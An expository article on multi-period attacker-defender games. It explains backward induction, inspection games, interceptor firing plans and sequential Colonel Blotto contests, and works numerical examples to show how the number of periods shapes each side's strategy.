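# Multi-period attacker-defender games and how the number of periods changes strategy

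## Players, periods and equilibrium

A multi-period attacker–defender game is a mathematical model of a conflict that runs for more than one round. The attacker tries to damage, steal or slip past something, the defender tries to stop the attacker, and their actions in one round can change their positions at the start of the next. These games belong to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, and to operations research, which applies mathematics to planning. They are used to model airport patrols, arms inspections, missile defence, terrorism and break-ins to computer networks.

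Much of the field developed from single-round games. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, pointed out that most homeland-security models covered only one period, while real attackers strike repeatedly or probe a computer system several times before they get in. A one-round model also makes little sense for choosing between building a wall and paying for another year of patrols, because that choice involves more than one period. Reviewers now compare models by time horizon as well as by the order of moves, as in *A review of attacker-defender games* (2024), which covers 127 journal articles from the previous fifteen years.

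The number of rounds can strongly affect strategy or not affect it at all. In some games, a defender may spend heavily in the first round if there are ten rounds but nothing if there are two. In others, players use the same strategy in the first of a hundred rounds as in the last.

### What happens in a period

Each round of the game is a period, or stage, and the number of periods is the horizon. The number of periods left includes the current one, so it is one in the last period. By a common convention, the defender is "she" and the attacker is "he". In every period, the defender decides how to protect her assets, and the attacker decides whether to strike, and where or how hard. The result often depends partly on chance, and each side then receives a payoff.

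The order of moves depends on what each side knows. In a simultaneous-move game, neither side knows the other's choice when making its own, though the two need not act at the same moment, as Zhuang and colleagues note. In the main alternative, the defender moves first and the attacker sees that move before choosing. Most multi-period models use one of these two arrangements within each period, according to *A Review of Attacker–Defender Games and Cyber Security* (2024), though a few add a third move in which the defender can retaliate.

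Modellers use a contest success function to give the chance that an attack succeeds, given the effort on each side. The simplest is a/(a+d), where a is the attacker's effort and d the defender's. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) describes the common generalisation, which raises both efforts to a power μ. If the attacker puts in 1 and the defender 3, the attack succeeds with probability 1/4 when μ is 1 and 1/10 when μ is 2. As μ grows without limit, the side making the larger effort becomes certain to win. Another family of formulas depends on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) works out the assumptions behind each family. If both sides double their effort, the ratio formula gives the same odds, while the difference formula moves the odds further towards the side making the larger effort.

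In the baseline version of Zhuang and colleagues' model, the target is worth 20 to each side, an attack has effort 1, and a period of police patrols gives a defence of 2. An attack then succeeds one time in three, so the attacker expects to gain 20/3, or about 6.7, minus the cost of attacking. In a single period he attacks if the cost is 6 but not if it is 8. If he attacks, the defender expects to lose the same 6.7, plus whatever she spent.

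In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. The patrol example is not quite zero-sum, because the money the attacker spends does not benefit the defender. Many classic models still assume a zero-sum game because that makes them far easier to solve.

Later payoffs usually count for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies a payoff once for each period of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 two periods from now counts as 8.1 today. A myopic player considers only the current period's payoff, while a forward-looking player considers the sum of discounted payoffs through the last period. *Modeling cumulative defensive resource allocation against a strategic attacker* (2018) compares the two kinds of defender, with and without defences that carry over into later periods.

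### What counts as a solution

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In attacker–defender games the strategies are often mixed, meaning that a player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose the defender can watch only one of two equally valuable doors. If she always watches the left one, the attacker takes the right. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, he gets through half the time whichever door he picks. He can guarantee the same success rate by choosing his door with a coin toss too. The value of this zero-sum game is therefore one half, the success rate that each side can guarantee whatever the other does.

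When the defender moves first and the attacker observes her choice, the usual model is a Stackelberg game. She commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and he responds. The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a system based on this model, called ARMOR, to place checkpoints and dog patrols. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) use a small game to show how much a player can gain by committing. Each cell gives the payoff of the defender, who may commit, followed by the attacker's.

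| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defender plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The defender earns one more from a than from b, whatever the attacker does. If they move simultaneously, she therefore plays a, he plays c, and she gets 1. Suppose instead that she commits to choosing between a and b by tossing a fair coin, and he sees this commitment before he moves. Then c and d each earn him 0.5. By the standard convention, he breaks the tie in her favour by playing d, and she gets 2.5. The result barely depends on this convention, because she could play b slightly more than half the time, which would make him strictly prefer d and still earn her almost 2.5.

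Korzhyk and colleagues explain that, with that convention, the defender never does worse by committing first than in a Nash equilibrium, since she could always commit to her Nash strategy. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the two solutions give the same answer. The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker observes the defender's strategy. If surveillance is expensive or the officers are undercover, the simultaneous game may describe the situation better.

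Games with several periods need a stricter test than Nash equilibrium, because a strategy has to specify an action for every possible history of play, and some of those actions may be empty threats. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* give the example of a firm defending its market against a newcomer. If the newcomer stays out, he gets 0 and the firm gets 2. If he enters, both get 1 when the firm accommodates him and −1 when it fights. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, because a newcomer who believes the threat does best to stay away. But once he has entered, the firm gets 2 less by fighting than by accommodating him, so he has no reason to believe the threat.

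Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game after every possible history, including histories the players never expect to reach (Yang and Rinard, 2023, *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*). Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, according to the survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*. In the market game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium has the newcomer enter and the firm accommodate.

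### Solving a game from its last period

Backward induction is a method for finding subgame perfect equilibria. The analyst solves the last period first, for every situation the players might face in it, then uses those results to solve the period before, and so on back to the first period.

A multi-period model summarizes the history of play in a state, which is everything carried into a period that still matters: unspent resources, surviving targets, working defences, and each side's beliefs about the other. The continuation value is what a player expects to earn from the next period to the end, given the state that the current period leads to.

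Write $V_t(s)$ for the value of a zero-sum game, to the attacker, when the state is $s$ and $t$ periods are left. Let $u(s,a,d)$ be today's payoff when the attacker does $a$ and the defender does $d$, let $P(s' \mid s,a,d)$ be the probability that the next state is $s'$, and let $\beta$ be the discount factor. Then

$$V_t(s) = \text{val}\Big[\, u(s,a,d) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,d)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_0(s) = 0,$$

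where "val" means the value of the one-period game whose payoffs stand inside the brackets. In words, the value of a state with t periods left is the equilibrium value of a one-period game in which each outcome pays today's payoff plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, with t−1 periods left. The players face a single period each time, but with payoffs that take the future into account.

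*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives the recursion in terms of the average payoff per period, which changes only the scale, and calls its formulas the Shapley equations. They go back to Lloyd Shapley, whose 1953 stochastic games were the first general dynamic model of a game, according to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018). The recursion holds because the attacker can guarantee himself at least the value on the right by playing his best mix in the bracketed game today and playing optimally from tomorrow, and the defender can hold him to that value by doing the same. Each side therefore has an optimal mix that depends only on the current state and the number of periods left.

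When the game is not zero-sum, each side has its own continuation values, and an equilibrium of the bracketed game replaces its value. That game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, or none of the kind the modeller allows. Zhuang and colleagues consider only equilibria without randomisation and keep those with the highest combined payoff, though they admit that this is an odd rule for adversaries. The rule a modeller uses to select an equilibrium in the last period affects every earlier period.

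The recursion also works when the defender moves first in each period. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, study a game in which successful strikes remove targets permanently. Once they add continuation values to the payoffs, each period has exactly the form of a one-period Stackelberg security game. Their defender commits anew each period after seeing which targets survive. If she could instead commit at the outset to a plan for the whole game, the recursion above would not in general give the solution.

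### A barrier that lasts

In a small example of the method, the attacker strikes a site in every period, and each strike does expected damage of 10. The defender can buy a barrier for 10 that works immediately, lasts to the end of the game and cuts the expected damage of each strike to 6. There is no discounting, and the state is whether the barrier stands.

With one period left and no barrier, the defender loses 16 if she buys one (10 for the barrier and 6 in damage) and 10 if she doesn't, so she doesn't buy. With two periods left, she loses 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 if she buys now. If she waits, she loses 10 now and 10 in the last period, for a total of 20, so she waits. With three periods left, she loses 10 + 18 = 28 if she buys now. If she waits, she loses 10 now plus the 20 from the two-period problem, for a total of 30, so she buys.

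| Periods left | Loss if she buys now | Loss if she waits | Best choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | wait | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | wait | 20 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 | buy | 28 |
| 4 | 34 | 38 | buy | 34 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | buy | 40 |

The defender pays 10 for the barrier once, and it saves her 4 in every remaining period, so buying it reduces her total loss only if at least three periods remain. A longer game therefore favours buying, and buying early, because the price stays at 10 and each period of delay loses a saving of 4. A myopic defender would see that buying the barrier raises her loss in the current period from 10 to 16, including the price. She would never buy it, and would lose 50 over five periods instead of 40.

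Discounting weakens the case for buying. With a discount factor of 0.8, three periods of savings are worth 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 = 9.76, just short of the price of 10, so she buys only with four or more periods left. At 0.6 or below, the savings never exceed 10, however long the game lasts.

Now suppose the attacker can see the barrier and choose whether to strike. Each strike costs him 7, and he gains whatever damage he does. He earns 3 by striking an open site and loses 1 by striking a protected one, so he stops attacking once the barrier is up. The barrier then saves the defender 10 a period instead of 4, so she breaks even by buying it with one period left and buys at once with two or more. The number of periods at which her strategy changes therefore depends on the attacker's response as well as the barrier's price.

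### Repetition without a link

Without the barrier, every period starts from the same state. MIT OpenCourseWare states a theorem for this case that if the one-period game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, so does the game repeated a known, finite number of times. In that equilibrium, the players repeat the one-period solution in every period, whatever has happened before.

The proof again uses backward induction. The last period has only one equilibrium, so the players play it whatever happened before. Each player's payoff from that period is therefore a constant added to every cell of the next-to-last period's game, and adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes none of that player's choices. The next-to-last period therefore has the same solution, and so on back to the first. In the market example, the newcomer enters and the firm accommodates him in every round. The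 firm might want to fight once to deter the next ninety-nine entries, but fighting would not affect later rounds because the end is fixed and everyone knows the payoffs.

The result can fail when the one-period game has several equilibria. Yang and Rinard describe a two-round game whose one-period version has one equilibrium that gives the first player 3 and another that gives 1. In the first round that player accepts 2, although switching actions would give 3, because the second player would respond to the switch by moving to the worse equilibrium in round two. The first player would gain 1 and then lose 2. Only the players' expectations about which equilibrium comes next link the two rounds. Yang and Rinard also show that for some games such behaviour appears only when the number of rounds is very large, so a modeller who doesn't find it over a few short horizons may be wrong to rule it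 out over longer ones.

A finite two-player zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender may have several equilibria, but they all give each player the same payoff, so the players cannot reward or punish each other by switching between them. If nothing carries over between periods and the last period is known, optimal play in each period is the same as in a one-period game, however many periods there are. Games without a known end need separate treatment.

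The number of periods changes strategy in these games only when something links the periods. The link may be a limited stock of moves, as in the inspection problem that Melvin Dresher posed in the early 1960s, or a budget or running cost that ties a series of battles together. One side may permanently lose forces or targets. Defences may last for more than one period, and attackers may save up resources. Beliefs can also link periods, because they shift as each side reads the other's signals and learns how it plays.

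## A limited number of moves to use before the end

An arms treaty may allow an inspector only a few visits a year, while the other side has dozens of chances to cheat. Dresher (1962), working at the RAND Corporation, modeled this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In one of Dresher's examples, a treaty bans nuclear tests, and the inspector may investigate only a fixed number of seismic events, any of which could be a hidden explosion. She can't split an inspection between periods as she could a sum of money, so in each period she either uses one, which leaves fewer for later, or keeps it.

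Ferguson and Melolidakis set out the standard version in *On the Inspection Game*. The game lasts n periods. The inspector can inspect in k of them, and the violator can commit at most one illegal act. If he acts while she is inspecting, she catches him and wins 1. If he acts while she isn't, she gets 0. If he never acts, she gets q, a number between 0 and 1. The game is zero-sum, so he loses q by obeying the rules and 1 by getting caught. He knows k and sees each inspection as it happens, but in each period both sides choose without knowing the other's choice.

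### Solving the two-period game

The state is the number of periods and inspections left. Write V(n, k) for the value of the game to the inspector. In any period where she has at least one inspection but too few to cover every remaining period, the players face this one-period game:

| | He acts | He waits |
|---|---|---|
| She inspects | 1 | V(n−1, k−1) |
| She doesn't inspect | 0 | V(n−1, k) |

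If the inspector has no inspections left, the inspectee acts freely, so V(n, 0) = 0. If she has one for every remaining period, he does best to obey, so V(n, n) = q.

In a game with two periods and one inspection, if the violator acts today, the inspector gets 1 if she inspects today and 0 if she doesn't. If he waits and she has inspected today, he can act tomorrow without risk, and she gets 0. If he waits and she has held back, she is certain to inspect tomorrow, so he obeys and she gets q. If she inspects today with probability p, she expects p when he acts and (1−p)q when he waits. He will pick whichever is lower, so she does best to make them equal, which gives p = q/(1+q). The same calculation from his side gives the same probability of acting today. The value of the game is also q/(1+q), which is 1/2 when q = 1 and 1/3 when q = 1/2.

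The "he acts" column contains 1 and 0 in every such period, so her expected payoff when he acts is always just p. In equilibrium that has to equal the value of the game. Her probability of inspecting now is therefore V(n, k) itself, while he acts now with probability 1 − V(n, k)/V(n−1, k). Michael Maschler solved the recursion for every q in 1966:

$$V(n,k) = q\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-1}{k}\,q^k}{\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n-k-1+j}{j}\,q^j}\right)$$

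E. Höpfinger independently found an equivalent formula in 1971. For q below 1 it can be rearranged into something easier to interpret. Let $B_m$ be the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Then

$$V(n,k) = q\;\frac{\Pr[B_{n-1}\le k-1]}{\Pr[B_n\le k]}.$$

### How the number of periods matters

When q = 1, obeying is as bad for him as getting caught, so he loses nothing by acting at some point. The value is then k/n, which depends only on the share of periods she can inspect, so one inspection in ten periods is worth as much as ten in a hundred. She can choose her k periods at random before the game starts, with every set equally likely, and he can choose his period the same way. Waiting until he has seen her last inspection doesn't help him, because she may save it for the final period and leave him no time to act.

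With q = 1/2, a single inspection and n periods left, the value of the game is 1/(n+1), and each side moves in the current period with that same probability. Both sides therefore mostly wait at first. Each moves with probability 1/11 when ten periods are left, 1/6 when five are left, and 1/3 when two are left. The same fraction appears in the Big Match, a game best known for its version with no fixed end.

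At the start of a ten-period game, the inspector has a 1/11 chance of inspecting in each of the first nine periods and a 2/11 chance in the last. If she hasn't yet inspected, her chance of inspecting in the current period rises as the game goes on, but only because there are fewer periods left to choose from. If she still has her inspection in the last period, the inspectee obeys, and she gets q without catching anyone.

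The formula gives these values when q = 1/2:

| Periods | One inspection | Two inspections | Inspections for half the periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.179 | 0.401 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.425 |

If the stock of inspections stays fixed, doubling the length of a long game roughly halves its value to the inspector. If the stock grows in proportion to the length, she does slightly better in longer games, and the last column approaches q. To see why, suppose she inspects in each period with probability q. The other player then expects to lose q whether or not he acts, so he gains nothing by cheating. She can do this until her inspections run out, which rarely happens until near the end of a long game if she starts with enough to inspect in at least a fraction q of the periods.

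### A violator who can act in every period

Ferguson and Melolidakis also consider a violator with many chances, using toxic waste as an example. A firm has truckloads of waste and can try to dump one in the river each day. Getting caught costs the firm 1 per load, and legal disposal costs q per load. The game continues after the firm is caught. At the end, an inspector visits the firm's base and makes it dispose of any remaining waste legally.

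Suppose the firm has one load for every day. The inspector's best plan is then to inspect with probability q each day, however many days and inspections remain, unless she has enough inspections to cover all the remaining days. With 20 days, one inspection and q = 1/2, she uses her inspection on the first day half the time, compared with one time in 21 in the one-act game with the same numbers. Ferguson and Melolidakis point out that inspecting so early goes against the usual advice to keep a threat in reserve, since the opponent can act freely once she has used her only inspection.

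The difference arises because a violator in the one-act game can save his only act for a time when the inspector may have no inspections left, whereas in the waste game each day has its own load. What he does with today's load doesn't change tomorrow's game, so the value of that game doesn't affect his choice. If the inspector inspects with probability p, the violator's expected loss today is p if he dumps and q if he disposes of the waste legally, so he is indifferent only when p = q.

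The inspector still loses something by using the inspection early, but that loss affects only the firm's behaviour, because in a mixed equilibrium each side's probabilities make the other side indifferent. The firm dumps today with a probability equal to what a saved inspection is worth to the inspector tomorrow. With one inspection, n days left and q = 1/2, this probability is 1 − (1/2)^(n−1), which is 1/2 with two days left, 3/4 with three, and almost exactly 1 with twenty. So the firm dumps more often in longer games, while the inspector's plan stays the same. Over twenty days the firm expects to pay almost exactly 1 in total, against 10 if it disposed of every load legally.

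### Violations the inspector never sees

When there can be several violations, the recursion awkwardly assumes that the inspector knows after each period whether the other side cheated, even if she didn't inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies a game where this assumption would matter. The violator may cheat several times, each success can have a different reward, and the game ends when the inspector catches him. In the paper's example, he steals nuclear material bit by bit, and the theft that completes a bomb is worth the most.

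The inspector's best plan depends only on the periods and inspections left, not on how many violations the violator still intends or what they are worth, so she can follow it without knowing what she has missed. The probabilities are the same as in the one-act game. If the penalty for getting caught equals the reward at stake (q = 1/2), she uses a single inspection now with probability 1/(n+1).

When only one violation is possible, the reason for this is simple. If the inspectee has already got away with it, nothing the inspector does matters any more, so she may as well act as if the violation is still to come. For several violations, von Stengel offers no comparable intuition and regards the algebraic proof as the best explanation available.

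Von Stengel proves that the result holds only when the penalty is proportional to the reward. Suppose two periods and one inspection are left, the next violation is worth r to the violator, and he loses f if he is caught. The inspector should then inspect now with probability 1/(2 + f/r). If f is always 1, this probability is 1/3 when the next violation is worth 1 and 2/5 when it is worth 2, so she would need to know how many violations he had already committed. If f equals r, it is 1/3 in both cases. Proportionality is a strong condition, and a flat fine for thefts of very different importance would not meet it.

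The violator's behaviour also doesn't depend on the length of the game if every violation is worth the same, he can cheat as often as he likes, and getting caught ends the game with no further penalty. With n periods and k inspections left, he cheats now with probability 1/(k+1), whatever n is. If the inspector has one inspection left, for example, he cheats half the time whether three periods remain or three hundred. In that case, inspecting now gains her n/2 if he cheats, because it also stops all his later violations, and loses her n/2 if he obeys, because he can then cheat freely in every remaining period. A longer game raises both amounts equally, so his probability of cheating stays the same. The inspector inspects with probability k/n, which falls as the game gets longer, so the pattern is the reverse of the one in the waste game.

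### Announcing the plan in advance

So far, the inspector has gained from every violation she catches. In arms control she may not, because a discovered violation means that the treaty has failed to deter. Maschler therefore gave both sides a loss when the inspector catches the violator. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) shows that in this kind of game, if she has fewer inspections than periods, he cheats with positive probability no matter how large the penalty is.

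The inspector can do better by publicly committing to her random plan, for instance by using a roulette wheel whose odds the violator can check. This is called inspector leadership, a Stackelberg game with the inspector as leader. Von Stengel, extending Maschler's result, shows that she commits to the same probabilities as before, but the violator now obeys while she has inspections left and cheats only once they have run out.

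In a two-period example, an inspector can inspect once and an inspectee can violate the rules once. Both get 0 if he never violates. An undetected violation gives him 1 and her −1, and a detected one gives him −1 and her −1/2. Without commitment, she inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, he violates in that period with probability 2/3, and her expected loss is 2/3. If she can commit to her strategy, she still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3. This leaves him indifferent between violating and obeying in that period, and by the usual tie-breaking convention he obeys. If she inspects in the first period, he violates undetected in the second. Otherwise, she inspects in the second period and he obeys again. Her expected loss falls to 1/3, while his expected gain is 1/3 with or without commitment.

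The inspector's promise has to be binding. If she were sure that the inspectee would obey today, she would rather save the inspection for tomorrow, and he would know it.

Commitment helps less in longer games if the inspector still has only one inspection. With these payoffs, it cuts her expected loss from 0.67 to 0.33 in a two-period game, from 0.95 to 0.82 in a ten-period game, and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a twenty-period game. In a long game, the inspection will probably happen with many periods left, and a patient violator can wait until it is over.

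### What both sides have to know

These results assume that the violator sees the inspections, that an inspection never misses, and that everyone knows when the game ends.

The violator's ability to watch and react matters mainly in short games, at least when there is only one inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger compare the game with one in which both sides fix their plans at the start. If the violator's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation and −1 for a detected one, his expected payoff over two periods is 0 with a fixed plan and 1/3 if he can watch and react. Over ten periods, the figures are 0.80 and 0.82. A single inspection in ten periods will probably miss him anyway, so he gains little by watching for it.

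An inspector who can miss cheating is more likely to inspect early. With the same payoffs, two periods and one inspection, she inspects in the first period with probability 1/3 if she never misses, 0.4 if she misses a quarter of the time, and 1/2 if she misses at least half the time. Cheating is more attractive when she may miss it, so she has to inspect more often in the first period to offset that. Once she misses more than half the time, he will cheat in the last period even when he is certain that she will inspect, and each side is then equally likely to act in either period. Misses also complicate the recursion when she has more than one inspection, because if she inspects and finds nothing, she can't tell whether he obeyed or cheated undetected.

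Hohzaki (2006), in *A Compulsory Smuggling Model of Inspection Game Taking Account of Fulfillment Probabilities*, builds imperfect patrols into a game between customs and a smuggler who has to make a set number of runs. With one run to make, customs patrol today with probability k/n and the smuggler goes with probability 1/n. How good the patrols are affects the value of the game but not these plans. With several runs, capture costs him all the runs he has not yet made, so he puts them off. In Hohzaki's numerical example a patrol that meets a smuggler catches him half the time, and he gets through 30% of the time. With three patrols and three runs left, the probabilities for the current day are:

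| Days left | Customs patrol | Smuggler goes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The smuggler goes on the first of the seven days with probability 0.33, compared with 0.43 if he spread his three runs evenly. With four days left he can skip only one, and he often skips the first because a patrol is almost certain that day. The length of the game also decides which side comes out ahead. The customs' expected payoff in these four games rises from −0.50 with seven days to 0.83 with four.

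Knowing n is probably the hardest of the three assumptions to meet. In the test-ban example the periods are seismic events, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Von Stengel suggests making n random but leaves that game unsolved. Even where the calendar is fixed, the modeller has to decide how long a period is. In these games an inspection catches only a violation made in the same period, so a natural choice is the time within which detection would still be useful. Avenhaus and Krieger report that for nuclear material the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the time needed to turn it into weapon components, from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. A year would then have 52 periods for plutonium metal and one for low-enriched uranium, and the inspector's best plan would be very different. Avenhaus and Krieger also looked for real uses of the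 customs version and found none in the open literature, though they suspect that confidential ones exist.

### Interceptors and threats that don't choose

A missile defender with a limited stock of interceptors faces a similar problem, but the missiles arrive regardless of how many interceptors she has left. Atkinson and Kress (2025), in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, study a defender who meets a random number of identical threats one after another. She can fire several salvos at each threat, and sees after each salvo whether it worked. Since the threats don't respond to what she does, she has no reason to randomise.

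The number of threats matters mainly because it determines whether the defender will run out of interceptors. If she will, she should never fire more than one at a time at the same threat, because if two hit it, one is wasted. Suppose she has 100 interceptors that each hit 70% of the time, and faces 200 threats. She can expect to destroy 70 and about 130 to get through, whether she allows one, two or three successive shots per threat.

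If the defender has enough interceptors, she first decides how much risk of a leak she can accept, then spreads her shots over as many salvos as possible, with the smaller salvos first. The horizon here is the number of chances to fire at a single threat. If she is willing to use up to five interceptors on each threat, the best plan with one chance is to fire all five. With two chances it is to fire one and then four, and with three it is to fire one, one and then three. The probability of a leak is 0.24% in each case, but the expected number of interceptors used per threat falls from 5 to 2.2 to 1.57. She saves the largest salvo for the last chance, when there is no reason to hold interceptors back, and the early shots usually stop the threat before then.

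In Atkinson and Kress's model, the defender uses the same firing plan against every threat until she is almost out of interceptors. Their calculations therefore show how well a fixed plan does against different numbers of threats, not how she should adjust it as her stock shrinks.

They do let the attacker decide one thing before the first launch, which is his distance. From further away he can launch more threats before the defender finds him, but she gets more chances to fire at each. In one of their examples he can launch an average of 6 threats at short range, 12 at medium range and 18 at long range. If her interceptors hit 70% of the time, long range is clearly best for him. If they hit 90% of the time, none of the three ranges gives him a good result.

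## A series of battles fought from a budget or at a cost

Money, ammunition and staff time can be divided, unlike inspections, so a defender who faces a series of battles has to decide how much to put into each one. The best allocation depends on what happens to the resources she doesn't use.

Models of sequential contests assume either that each side starts with a fixed budget that has no use outside the contest, or that effort costs money, so a side that stops fighting keeps what it would have spent. A mortar shell fits the first assumption, because an army can save it for a later battle but it has no civilian use. *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War* (Klumpp, 2021) sorts the research on sequential contests by which assumption it makes. A defender with a fixed budget gains nothing by giving up, since her leftover resources would be worthless, but a defender who pays for her effort may do better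 to give up at once, especially if she has many battles ahead.

### Colonel Blotto, one battle at a time

The standard model of a fixed budget is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide limited resources among several battlefields. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to a 1921 paper by the mathematician Émile Borel, and its name to a 1950 memorandum by Gross and Wagner for the US Air Force. In the classic version, both sides allocate all their resources simultaneously, and whichever side has the larger force on a battlefield wins it. Each side generally has to randomise, because its opponent could exploit a predictable split. If a defender with 60 units always put 15 on each of four battlefields, an attacker with 40 could win two of them by sending 16 to each, but would win none by spreading his force evenly.

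In the sequential version, the battles come one at a time in a known order. Both sides choose their effort for the current battle simultaneously, then see who won and what each side spent before the next battle starts. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2022), in *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games*, study this game with the ratio formula a/(a+d) for the chance of winning a battle. Each side tries to maximise the total value of the battles it wins. They prove that there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each side always divides what it has left in proportion to the prizes still to come. A side with B left, facing prizes $x_t, \dots, x_m$, spends

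$$B\,\frac{x_t}{x_t+\dots+x_m}$$

on the current battle. If the prizes are equal, it simply divides its remaining budget by the number of battles left.

Suppose the defender has a budget of 60, the attacker has 40 and all battles are worth the same. Over four battles they spend 15 and 10 on each, and over ten battles they spend 6 and 4. In both cases the defender wins each battle with probability 0.6. A longer series spreads both sides' resources more thinly but doesn't change the odds. Unequal prizes don't change the odds either. If four battles had prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, she would spend 6, 12, 18 and 24, he would spend 4, 8, 12 and 16, and she would still win each with probability 0.6.

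Anbarci and colleagues prove the result by considering a side that departs from the rule in one battle and then returns to it. For example, an attacker with 40 against the defender's 60 for four equal battles might spend 20 on the first instead of 10. His chance of winning it rises from 0.40 to 0.57. But he then has 20 left against the defender's 45, so his chance in each of the other three battles falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and he expects to win 1.49 battles instead of 1.6. Each extra unit of effort adds less to his chance in the first battle than the one before, and the loss in the other three is greater than the gain. Algebraically, every such departure lowers a side's expected number of wins, whether it spends too much or too little. In a game with a fixed end, if no single departure helps in any situation, no combination of departures helps either.

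The rule doesn't require a side to know who won the earlier battles or how much the opponent has left, which helps explain why fighting the battles in sequence makes no difference here. Friedman (1958) had found the same proportional split for two sides that fight all their battles at the same time. In the inspection games, by contrast, a violator could gain by watching for the last inspection.

### When the proportional rule fails

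The result depends on how steeply the chance of winning rises with effort. Anbarci and colleagues state a general version for the ratio formula with any exponent μ, but they prove only that small shifts of resources don't help. With a high exponent, large shifts can. Suppose the exponent is 3, the defender has a budget of 60, the attacker has 40, and there are two equal battles. If both sides split evenly, the attacker expects to win 0.46 battles. If he instead puts all 40 into the first battle against the defender's 30 and gives up the second, he expects to win 0.70. With an exponent of 1 or less, this problem can't arise, because each extra unit in a battle adds less to the chance of winning than the one before.

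The rule also works when budgets change unexpectedly. Suppose the attacker receives another 20 after the first two of four battles. He then has 40 against the defender's 30, spreads it over the two remaining battles, and wins each with probability 0.57. If he had known the extra money was coming, he would have spent more of his own money beforehand.

Anbarci and colleagues leave open whether the proportional equilibrium is the only one. The question matters less with two sides, because the game is then in effect zero-sum and each side's expected winnings are the same in every equilibrium.

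A side that gets back part of what it spends may no longer spread its effort evenly across battles. Sela and Erez (2013) studied contests with equal prizes and budgets that shrink by only a fraction of the effort used. They found an equilibrium in which effort never rises from one battle to the next and may fall. Resources that come back are more useful early, when more battles remain in which to reuse them.

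The sides may also value the same battlefield differently. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024), one side commits to how it divides its whole budget before the other responds. In some cases where the leader's budget is large enough, both sides do better than they would by choosing simultaneously. The problem changes again if the defender has to learn her opponent's habits as she spends, or move her forces across a network between battles.

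### First to win most of the battles

Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon (2019), in *The dynamics of majoritarian Blotto games*, study a series with an odd number of battles, N, in which the first side to win more than half of them takes the whole prize. Each side has a reason to save for the last battle, which would decide the winner, but also a reason to spend early, because the series may end before then. These incentives balance exactly, so each side spends 1/N of its budget on every battle that takes place, whatever the score.

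*Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games* (Klumpp and Konrad, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full proof. It compares two consecutive battles. If a side plans to spend different amounts on them, evening out the amounts raises its chance of winning both and lowers its chance of losing both, so the side can improve any uneven plan. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 40 plays a best-of-three series against a defender who splits a budget of 60 evenly. If the attacker also splits evenly, he wins each battle with probability 0.4 and the series with probability 0.35. If he instead spends 20 on each of the first two battles, he wins each of them with probability 0.5. He has nothing left for a third, so he must win both, which happens with probability 0.25.

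Klumpp and Konrad also prove that the even split occurs in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stronger result than Anbarci and colleagues establish for their game. The proof requires effort to have sufficiently diminishing returns, which for the ratio formula means an exponent of 1 or less. According to Liu and colleagues, Li and Zheng (2021) found that an even split remains a good strategy when neither side fully knows how the other is allocating its resources.

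The side that loses the first battle is less likely to win the series, but it spends just as much on the next battle and has the same chance of winning it. The number of battles therefore affects the result through arithmetic alone. A side that wins each battle with probability 0.6 wins the series with these probabilities:

| Battles in the series | Stronger side wins the series |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
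| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.73 |
| 21 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.98 |

A weaker side should therefore prefer a short series, where luck counts for more. But Klumpp and Konrad give examples in which a longer series helps the weaker side, because each side has some strength that doesn't come out of its budget. In one of them, each side's effort in a battle is what it spends plus one free unit. With budgets of 3 and 1, the stronger side wins a single battle with probability 0.67, but its chance of winning the series falls towards one half as the series gets longer, because spending per battle shrinks towards zero while the free unit stays the same size. With budgets of 20 and 5, the stronger side's chance of winning the series rises to 0.87 at eleven battles and then falls.

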